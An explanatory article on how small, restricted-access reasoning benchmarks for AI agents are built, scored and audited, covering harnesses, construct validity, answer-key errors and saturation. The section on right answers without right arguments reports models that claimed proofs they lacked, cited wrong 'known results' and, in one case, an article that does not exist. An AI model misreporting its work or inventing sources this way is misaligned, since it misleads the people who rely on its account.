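# Designing and judging small, restricted-access benchmarks for reasoning and tool-using AI agents

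## What these benchmarks are and how an agent is scored on them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers give the same tasks to several systems and compare how many each completes successfully. Reasoning benchmarks consist of hard questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with short answers that a program can check. Many are small. One famous mathematics contest has 30 problems a year, and AI companies rank their models against their rivals' on tests not much longer than that.

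Until recently, benchmarks usually tested a language model on its own, a program that takes in text and produces text. Now they often test an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can reason, call tools such as a Python interpreter or a web search, and read the results before it answers. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, its tools and its limits, so anyone judging the score has to know how the agent reached its answer and how that answer was marked.

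### One problem, from question to mark

Each item in the benchmark consists of a question and its reference answer. For example, the question might be how many whole numbers n from 1 to 1,000 make n² + n + 1 divisible by 21, and the reference answer would be 95. The reference answers to all the items form the answer key, which the agent should never see.

The software around the model, called the harness, starts the run. It sends the model the question, a list of tools and the limits, then carries out whatever tool calls the model makes and records everything. A run might go like this:

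1. The model works out that only the remainder of n on division by 21 matters, and that the remainders 4 and 16 are the ones that qualify. Since 1,000 divided by 21 is a little under 48, it estimates 48 numbers of each kind, 96 in all. To check, it writes a short Python loop that tries every n, but leaves out the print command. The harness runs the code and returns nothing.
2. The model sends the loop again, this time with a print command. The harness returns 95.
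3. The model recounts. The numbers with remainder 4 run from 4 to 991, and there are 48 of them. The numbers with remainder 16 run from 16 to 982, and there are only 47. It submits 95.

The harness compares 95 with the answer key and gives one point. A step is one cycle of model output, plus any tool call and its result, so this run took three steps, though some benchmarks count them differently. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the reasoning, code and results. Because the harness checks only the final answer, a lucky guess of 95 would also have earned the point. Without Python, the same model might well have submitted 96 and scored zero, even though nearly all its reasoning was sound.

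Accuracy is the share of items that the agent answers correctly, so 24 right out of 30 is 80%. If the tester runs each item several times, accuracy is the average over the runs. For its *AIME* leaderboard, the testing company Vals AI gave each model 60 questions from two years of the 30-problem contest and ran each question eight times, for a total of 480 attempts. The top score of 98.13% corresponds to 471 correct attempts.

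### The harness is part of the score

Epoch AI, a research group, documents a real harness in unusual detail in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 is its set of research-level mathematics problems. The model gets a Python tool and a separate tool for submitting its answer. Python keeps nothing in memory between calls and returns only what the code prints, so Epoch AI warns in its prompt about the slip in step 1 above. Each call can take up to 30 seconds. A run's budget is the limit on steps, tokens, time or money at which the harness stops it. Here the budget is 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), counting both input and output. At 660,000 tokens, the harness forces the model to submit in its next message. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0.

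Marking is nearly trivial when the answer is a whole number. Vals AI tells the model to put its final answer in a box, extracts the contents and compares them with the key. Multiple-choice questions need a little more care. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which covers a set of graduate-level science questions, the harness searches the response for a few fixed phrasings such as "answer is (C)", so a model that chose the right option but worded it differently would get no credit. Free-form answers are harder still, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium met this problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that they used a second language model, o3-mini, to judge whether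 a response matched the key.

Even a simple harness involves such decisions. The documentation of *AIME 2025*, a public implementation, records a fix from May 2026. The marking code used to crash when a model ran out of tokens while reasoning and returned an empty response, and it now marks such a response as wrong. That seems right, but it means some of the zeros behind a published score can reflect a token limit more than the model's mathematical ability.

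The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on a series of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's own reasoning state between requests, and that run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). Such differences also make it hard to compare scores from different testers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's early FrontierMath results did not match Epoch AI's: a more powerful scaffold (roughly, a harness), more computation per problem, or a different subset of the problems.

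### Four tests, and why they are small

Four benchmarks come up often. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, and their median score has historically been between 4 and 6 out of 15. GPQA Diamond is the hardest subset of GPQA, which stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, though mathematics makes up 41% of it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of 338 problems.

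| Benchmark | Items | Answer format | Tools | Who can see the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 a year, in two papers of 15 | Whole number from 0 to 999 | None in Vals AI's runs | Everyone; past papers are online |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | None in Vals AI's runs | Published dataset |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500, plus a private set | Short exact answer (76%) or one of five or more options (24%) | Varies; companies label some scores "with tools" | 2,500 are public; the maintainers keep the private set |
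| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 since the June 2026 revision | Python function that returns the answer, often an integer | Python; also web search in some 2025 runs | 2 are public, 41 private; OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to part of the collection |

The answer format affects how to interpret a score because it determines how well an agent can do by guessing. Blind guessing gets about 25% on GPQA Diamond and about 0.1% on AIME.

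AIME is small because a contest has a fixed length. The other three are small because expert questions are expensive and the makers discard most candidates. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, and drew on nearly 1,000 contributors. They logged more than 70,000 attempts at a question. About 13,000 of those stumped the language models of the day and went on to human reviewers, who cut them to 6,000 candidates before the final selection. GPQA Diamond contains only the questions from a larger set that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on its 2025 runs, an expert may need weeks for one Tier 4 problem, so writing a large set is impractical.

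The maintainers of a gated benchmark release its questions or answers only under certain conditions, or not at all. They do this mainly because a published question and its solution can spread across the web and end up in the next model's training data. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. An agent with web search could also look up a published answer during the test. Epoch AI could allow web search in its 2025 Tier 4 runs because the problems were not public. As the table shows, some benchmarks are more restricted than others. The drawback of gating is that outsiders cannot check questions they cannot read. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it reported errors in 42% of the problems.

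### Current scores

Three of the four tests are saturated, meaning top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates strong systems. Vals AI has stopped running AIME and GPQA Diamond on new models for this reason. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the last leader on AIME, with the 98.13% mentioned above. It also led Vals AI's final GPQA Diamond table in September 2026 with 95.45%, missing about nine of 198 questions. The next two models scored 95.20% and 94.70%, so the gap between first and third place was less than two questions.

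Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports a slightly higher score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The same page gives 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on the same questions as 96.0%, and the 0.3-point difference is too small to matter.

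Scores rose fastest on Tier 4. In 2025 the record was 13%, held by GPT-5 Pro, which had solved one more problem than the next model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI called the tier saturated in its launch announcement, and this score supports that description.

Models can still improve on Humanity's Last Exam. In the original paper, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and the early reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. In OpenAI's September 2026 launch table, the best score with tools was 65.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade of that model in November, so the best score may well be higher by now. Models also rank differently on different tests. In the September table, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but trailed it on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2%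 to 65.0%).

### The replacements

As tests saturate, researchers build harder ones, and those saturate too. Deveci and Ataman (2025) argue in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* that this happens both because models have improved and because many of the test sets have probably ended up in training data. A high score on an old public test doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmark designers can no longer rely on text-only, easily graded questions that human experts can solve within hours but AI cannot. It recommends giving up at least one of those features, such as by adding images, setting much longer tasks, or posing problems that no human has solved. Each of these changes takes more time and money per item, so the new benchmarks are unlikely to be much larger than the old ones.

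Most of these benchmarks are small so far. CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of research workflows that an agent carries out at a command line, each have 70 items. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, is larger, with 1,000 items. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The labels "refined" and "v2" suggest that the new tests need correcting, as the old ones did. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of general command-line work, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 and differs only in the programs that check the answers.

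The design problems recur even in a test built to avoid them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No solutions were known when the test began, so none could leak, and a proof-checking program marks the answers. But one mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose the problems by a method that Epoch AI calls highly subjective. The problems are public, so any published solutions will reach the training data of later models. The score also depends heavily on the budget, which Epoch AI set at $300 per problem, with one attempt each.

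Under those rules, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran GPT-6 Astra again with larger budgets and some changes to the setup, and the model solved three more problems. Each of those solutions cost at least $363, which is over the official limit. With a limit of $700 and some luck on the single attempt, the model could have scored 7%.

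## Deciding what a score should show

Before writing any questions, a benchmark's designers have to decide what claim its scores will support. Suppose an agent correctly answers 27 of the 30 problems in one year's AIME. People could cite that 90% score to support any of the claims below, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the row above |
|---|---|
| The agent solves these problems | A correct answer key, and reason to believe the agent had not seen the answers |
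| It solves problems of this kind | A definition of the kind, fresh problems that fit it, and a margin of error |
| It reasons well | Marks for its arguments as well as its answers, and good results on unrelated problems that also take reasoning |
| It can do research | Results on questions that nobody had answered, with experts in the field as judges |

Hardly anyone cares about the weakest claim, that an agent solved 30 old contest problems, because the answers are already on the web. A score is useful when it predicts something, such as how the agent will do on next year's contest. That prediction is fairly safe because next year's problems will be much like this year's. Concluding that the agent "reasons well" is a much bigger step, partly because people disagree about what reasoning is. It is often best to publish a narrow claim, such as "with Python and no web access, this agent finds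 the answers to about 90% of AIME problems".

### Construct validity

Researchers call an ability they can't measure directly, such as reasoning, a construct. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. About a fifth didn't define the ability, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested.

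The two main threats are that the test may cover too little of the ability and that the score may depend on something else, such as lucky guesses or the required answer format. Psychologists call these construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. AIME has thin coverage even of the kind of math it tests. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem writers pick numbers that are easy to work with on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers.

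Bean and colleagues also discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to test informal reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, which its makers weren't trying to test, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would go further and accept an expression such as 3 × 48 + 12 as the answer, leaving the calculation to the marking program. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are less comfortable with treating the result as a measure of "logical reasoning", which is the same jump as from the second row of the table to the third.

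### Right answers without right arguments

Contest problems are easy to mark, but they are also fairly predictable. Most AIME problems can be solved with familiar techniques, such as counting arguments or modular arithmetic. Contestants prepare by working through past papers, and language models have had access to those papers too. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can choose and apply known techniques, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems that need a new idea.

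A correct final answer doesn't show that the argument behind it is correct either. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced 60 olympiad-style proof problems, notes that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a case from MathArena, the mathematics evaluation platform they run. The problem concerns networks of dots and one-way arrows in which no dot touches more than four arrows. The task is to find the smallest fraction of the dots that is always enough to delete to break every loop. The answer is 3/7. A full solution needs a network of seven dots that requires three deletions, and a proof that no network requires deleting a larger fraction.

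About 10% of attempts answered 3/7 and received full credit under final-answer marking. These attempts found the example, but none correctly proved that no network is worse. Some cited "known results" that were wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro cited an article that doesn't exist.

In spring 2025, models did far better on final answers than on proofs. *MathArena* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reported that the best model averaged 87.6% on four final-answer contests. Even top models scored below 25% on the proofs of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models within hours of the release of that olympiad's problems, found that most scored below 5%.

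A year later the picture had changed a lot, though not for every model. These are scores that Dekoninck and colleagues published in 2026:

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |

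The columns cover different problems, so GPT-5.4's higher score in the second one doesn't mean that it is better at proofs than at final answers. It is more useful to compare how the models rank in each column. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but trailed it by 21 points on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 beat two other models on final answers but lost to both on proofs. An olympiad has only six problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using such small proof contests to compare models. Still, someone who used the final-answer scores to choose a model for writing proofs could have chosen a weaker one.

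Expert graders remain the best check. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave four of its proofs the full seven points and the other two a total of two points, although the system's own checking panel had cleared all six.

The gap persists in research-level mathematics. MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark takes final-answer questions from recent mathematics papers, and its ArXivLean benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 90% and 97% on three monthly editions of ArXivMath, but only 35.8% on ArXivLean. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on each of those ArXivMath editions but higher on ArXivLean, at 47.2%. Part of the gap reflects programming skill, because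 writing Lean is a kind of programming. How often the models have a real argument probably lies somewhere between the final-answer and Lean scores.

An agent's own account of what it has proved is easier evidence to collect. Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to prove 53 true statements and 53 false counterparts, twice each. It claimed a full proof in 66% of its responses to the true statements and 2% of its responses to the false ones, so its claims carry some information. The makers of a final-answer test could ask the agent whether it has a full proof and report its answers next to its accuracy. Those answers would be less useful from the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still sometimes claims proofs that are wrong.

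### How GPQA's makers chose its questions

Graduate science questions raise a different problem, because the selection process itself shaped what GPQA measures. David Rein and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry writes a difficult question with four options.
2. A second expert in the same field answers it and comments, and the writer can then revise it.
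3. A third expert answers the revised question.
4. Three skilled non-experts, who are experts in other fields, try it with unrestricted web access. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average, with large bonuses for correct answers.
5. The makers compare the answers and select subsets. A question enters the Diamond set if both validating experts got it right, or if one did and the other clearly described having made a mistake. Most of the non-experts must also have got it wrong.

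The whole exercise cost about $120,000, with experts earning nearly $100 an hour. It produced these human baselines:

| Set | Validating experts | Non-experts with web access |
|---|---|---|
| All the questions collected | 65%, or 74% after discounting clear slips | 34% |
| Diamond | 81.3% | At most 33%, because of the selection rule |

People often mix up the rows. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, for example, lists the 65% and 34% beside the 198 Diamond questions, though both figures describe the larger collection. The 81.3% comes from labindex, a site that tracks benchmarks. The documentation for *GPQA*, a public implementation, gives an expert baseline of 69.7%, which matches neither row.

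A new expert would probably score below Diamond's 81.3% expert baseline, because the makers chose questions partly by whether the validators behind that baseline answered them correctly. At least one of the two validators had to be right on every question, so expert accuracy could not have come out below 50%. If 81.3% is the validators' average, both were right on about 63% of the questions. Today's best models score about 96%, which is above the baseline, but their lead over a new expert would probably be larger.

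Selecting questions by the non-experts' answers removes those that a careful outsider could work out from general principles and keeps those that require years of training in the field. This filter is also noisy. Three people guessing blindly among four options have a 16% chance of getting at least two correct answers, so the filter would drop about one in six questions that no outsider understands. A question that each outsider has an even chance of solving would pass half the time.

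### Knowledge or reasoning?

Critics argue that GPQA tests specialist knowledge, and that AI companies mislabel it when they list it under "reasoning". If intelligent people with web access and half an hour can't answer a question, they presumably lack expertise, which a model trained on most of the scientific literature has.

The non-experts could look up any single fact, but they couldn't recognize which facts mattered and combine them, and that is at least partly reasoning. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, offer some indirect support. They found that eight open models wrote more on harder questions in both AIME and GPQA Diamond, a pattern that simple recall wouldn't obviously produce. But a model might also write more because it is unsure and repeating itself. In the same experiments, several models' longer attempts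 were less accurate than their shorter ones, even on problems of similar difficulty.

GPQA seems to test both, and a single accuracy figure can't separate them. A tester who needs to tell them apart could test the knowledge on its own, as Bean and colleagues suggest. Say an agent misses 20 questions. The tester could ask it for the relevant formula or fact in each case, then supply whatever it gets wrong and run the question again. If the agent now answers 15 of the 20 correctly, most of the errors came from gaps in knowledge. If it answers only three correctly, it had the facts but couldn't use them.

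### Answering from the options alone

Multiple choice adds another way to be right for the wrong reason. One sample item in the *GPQA* documentation asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell two energy levels apart. The intended solution uses the lifetimes of the two states to work out how blurred their energies are. But a solver can skip that calculation by noticing that if any of the smaller gaps were wide enough, the largest would be too, and the question would have two right answers. So the largest must be correct.

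Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They then tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where guessing gets 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by a language model, and 34% on SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA made with the help of language models. Guessing gets 10% on both.

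Chandak and colleagues say the original GPQA has explicit measures against such shortcuts, so the SuperGPQA figure shouldn't be applied to it. These results show that the right options differ from the wrong ones in ways a model can learn, but they don't prove that models use the shortcuts when they can see the question.

Taking the options away is a more direct test. Chandak and colleagues chose 126 GPQA Diamond questions that made sense without options and had a single right answer. They asked models for free-form answers and used a second model to compare each one with the reference answer. Accuracy fell by over 20%, the best model scored 60%, and some models changed places in the ranking. These were mid-2025 models, and current ones would surely do better, but the drop shows how much the options helped.

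Multiple-choice options help models partly by giving them feedback. Models usually worked out an answer first, and if it matched none of the options, they tried again or checked the options one by one. An agent working on a real problem gets no such feedback. A multiple-choice score therefore supports the claim that an agent can pick the right answer out of four, but the claim that it can produce the answer needs a separate test.

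### How tools change the test

Access to tools can change what an item measures, even when its wording stays the same. For example, an agent with Python can solve the earlier problem about n² + n + 1 with a short loop over all 1,000 numbers, without the number theory a solver would need on paper.

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10³⁰ would make the problem require some mathematics again, because no loop could finish. The agent would have to notice that the pattern repeats every 21 numbers, which gives 2(10³⁰ − 1)/21. An item's writer should try a brute-force script on it before describing it as a test of mathematical reasoning.

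Web search can likewise turn a science question that requires a derivation into a lookup, and researchers have tested this on GPQA by taking away agents' search tool. MathArena allows Python and other local software but not internet access, because the answers to its questions are in public papers. Dekoninck and colleagues present this as a compromise. A test without search is less realistic, since mathematicians search the literature, but a score with search might mean little.

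The effect of code on a score depends heavily on the items. MathArena used to include Project Euler, a series of math problems meant to be solved by computer, and allowed 20 tool calls per problem. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The closed models gained less because they had been better at rationing their calls. The old limit was fair in the sense that it was the same for every model, but Dekoninck and colleagues said they had been measuring whether models could solve the problems within 20 calls.

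On ArXivMath, code seems to matter much less. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on the September 2026 edition with local computing tools. In a side experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues tested it without tools on three other sets of 65 questions from September's papers, and it scored between 89% and 93%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% with tools and between 71% and 84% without. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and no human had reviewed those in the side experiment, but it suggests that an ArXivMath score mostly reflects the model's own mathematical ability, whereas a Project Euler score also reflects what the model can do with a computer. Either is reasonable to measure, as long as the report of the score says which tools the model had.

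### Whether benchmarks agree

If two tests measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should agree with each other (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should also distinguish mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity).

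Kendall's tau is a common measure of how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. Ignoring ties, it is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, calculated it for five mathematics benchmarks using 11 open models. OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two larger sets of olympiad-level problems, agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. AIME 2024 agreed only moderately with the other four, at 0.62 to 0.71, which means it put between one in seven and one in five pairs of models in the opposite order.

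AIME may measure something different, but its small size could explain much of the disagreement. It has only 30 problems and scores were low, so three of the models tied at exactly 16.7%, or five correct answers each. The same three scored 7%, 49% and 52% on OlympiadBench. A test that doesn't separate those models will disagree with other tests whatever it measures. Many current models have also been trained on AIME 2024 problems, which is another reason to treat its rankings with caution.

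Qian and colleagues' published scores also allow a crude check of the discriminant half. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and in 51 of them the two models have different AIME 2024 scores. OlympiadBench reverses the order of seven of those 51 pairs, and SuperGPQA reverses 16. AIME's ranking is therefore closer to the ranking from another mathematics test than to the one from a broad graduate-level test, as it should be if AIME measures mathematics in particular. This is modest evidence, because there are few models and none is near today's frontier.

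Dekoninck and colleagues report a much stronger link. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 have a correlation of 0.95 (on a different scale, where 1 means that the scores lie on a straight line). Language models helped to write the ArXivMath questions and human experts wrote the FrontierMath ones, so the result suggests that using language models to write questions did not distort the scores much. It is weaker evidence about what the tests measure, because strong models tend to do better at everything, and even quite different tests can correlate highly when the models range from weak to very strong. A better check would use models of similar overall strength.

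### From solving problems to doing research

Final-answer tests now come closer to research than contest problems did. In the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5%, which means 55 correct answers, so it got at least 23 of those 25 right. That is impressive, but people had already found the problems worth solving, and the benchmark's makers had turned each one into a question with a single answer.

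Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to choose a topic in AI mathematics evaluation, investigate it and write a blog post. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each wrote a technically strong post about a single problem, but a general audience couldn't follow either one. Only Claude Opus wrote a relevant post with new insights, and it still needed editing. Three members of the team judged one post per agent, which is too little evidence to rank the models. But Sol led the overall MathArena ranking at the time, and its score there would not have predicted how its post turned out.

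The natural standard for proofs is the one mathematicians apply to each other's work. Scientific American described a project that paid expert graders to assess AI systems' solutions to research problems. The graders met at Harvard for two days and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, which explains why so few benchmarks collect this kind of evidence.

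## Writing the questions and checking the answer key

If an item's reference answer is wrong, an agent that solves the problem gets no credit, and one that repeats the writer's mistake gets full credit. Wrong reference answers are surprisingly common, even in tests that professors write. Hard questions are also hard for their writers, and few other people can check their answers.

### Producing a sound item

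The earlier problem about n² + n + 1, whose correct answer is 95, can serve as an example.

1. The writer drafts the question, a full solution and one short answer that a program can check. Suppose the writer assumes that each of the two qualifying remainders gives 48 numbers, and puts 96 in the key.
2. A second expert solves the question without seeing the writer's solution, if possible by a different method. A short program that tries every n gives 95.
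3. The two experts compare their work, and a third decides if they can't agree. They then correct the key, reword the question or drop it. Here the writer recounts, finds only 47 numbers with one of the remainders, and changes the key to 95.
4. A tester runs the marking script on responses whose proper marks are already known. The script should accept "95" and "95.0", and reject "96", "95 or 96" and an empty response.
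5. The maintainers give users a way to report errors, preferably with a reward. When a correction changes any marks, they release a new version and re-mark old runs, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

In step 1, writers often leave out something they take for granted. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. One question, from the research-level test CritPt, asked for the energy of a small grid of interacting spins without defining the spin variables. Physicists define these variables in two ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The auditors fixed the question by writing out the formula.

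Step 2 calls for a fresh solution because a reader can easily miss an error in a plausible one. Humanity's Last Exam had a question about the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but its answer key gave −√2. The algebra in the writer's solution was right, but the last line of arithmetic was wrong. The drawback is the time this takes. Even for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, human review averaged three hours per task, as Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken*.

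Experts also disagree about why a model's answer was marked wrong. In four of the audits, Ansari and colleagues had two reviewers look at each of 196 questions where this had happened and decide whether the fault lay with the question or its key, the marking, or the model. The reviewers agreed in 140 cases, and a third reviewer settled the other 56. In 34 of those 56, both reviewers thought the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether to blame the marking or the question or its key.

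Marking scripts are simple, but they can cause many scoring errors. A question in PHYBench, another of the six, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The script gave this zero, although it equals the key's answer, √6P/18. The model was marked wrong in all five attempts on 56 PHYBench questions. The auditors attributed 40 of these failures to the script and only three to the model.

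### How FrontierMath came to need 135 corrections

FrontierMath had most of these safeguards from the start. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). The makers also wanted "guessproof" answers, such as large numbers, that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. They gave a random subsample a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, roughly the rate in other well-known datasets. They promised more expert review and larger rewards for finding errors.

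The estimate then rose. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the original estimate at 7%. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems at that point, and assumed 10% to be conservative. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12, with these changes:

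| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical. All the scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed about the same. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old scores were therefore probably good enough for choosing between models, but they greatly understated how much of this mathematics AI could do.

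The October 2025 analysis shows how errors in a benchmark can mislead careful people. Epoch AI pooled all its runs, from many models, and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the day, even after allowing for errors in 10%. We now know that about 43% of the problems in those tiers had errors. For some of the problems that looked impossible, a correct answer would probably have been marked wrong. Repeated failure by every model is a reason to check the answer key before calling an item hard.

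Epoch AI's notices don't explain why the errors lasted for a year and a half, but its earlier reports suggest some reasons. When FrontierMath came out, the best models solved less than 2% of it, so everybody expected their answers to differ from the key. Each problem takes experts hours or days, so solving them all again would take a long time. If the 42% rate also held in the subsample that got a second review, the reviewers caught only about one error in eight, though this is a rough comparison because the collection changed after 2024. The problems were also private, so very few outsiders could spot a mistake. And Epoch AI corrected errors as it found them, so the 2% in October included only known errors that hadn't yet been fixed, and the true rate could have been far higher.

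### The ceiling on scores

If a multiple-choice test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, had the wrong option in the key for 10 of them, an agent that answered every question correctly would score 188, or about 95%. An agent that scored 192 must have chosen at least four of the wrong answers in the key. It might have made the same mistakes as the question writers, seen the key in training or guessed luckily. A score above 95% on this test is therefore not evidence of greater scientific ability.

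The ceiling is less sharp if the flawed questions have no correct option, because a perfect solver then has to guess. With four options, it will match the key on about 2.5 of every 10 such questions. If the test has ten of them, its expected score is 190.5 points, or 96.2%. GPT-6 Astra's top score on GPQA Diamond, as Artificial Analysis reports it, is 96.3%. A perfect solver would get about that score on a test with ten such questions, but so would a model that misses about seven questions on a test with no errors. We can't tell from the score alone which is closer to the truth. Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026 without estimating how many of its questions are invalid, but that number hardly affects whether the benchmark is saturated.

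GPQA suggests using expert agreement to estimate the ceiling. On the full collection of questions, agreement was 74% after discounting clear slips, so up to 26% of the questions might be flawed. The paper therefore does not treat gains above 74% as purely the result of better scientific ability. The estimated ceiling could be too low, because experts can get a sound question wrong without noticing their slip, or too high, because they can agree with the writer for a bad reason. For the Diamond set, which was filtered by expert agreement, the paper puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%. It guesses that the share is near the top of that range, but has no measurement to support this.

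The makers themselves raised an objection to treating any such figure as a hard limit, which is that people can often give the "right" answer to a flawed question. One GPQA question about quantum computing misuses a technical term and contains a wrong coefficient. The first validating expert admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the option in the key, and said a solver could have found it by ruling out the options that broke two general rules. The second expert pointed out the bad wording, but it stayed because the procedure allowed only one revision, after the first expert's comments.

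Models can presumably find such answers too, so scores can keep rising past the ceiling and even rank the models consistently. The makers think such gains would increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes. That is a real skill, but probably not the one people have in mind when they cite a GPQA score.

### How filtering for difficulty collects errors

Humanity's Last Exam shows how a test can end up with many more errors than its writers made. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature agent and outside experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

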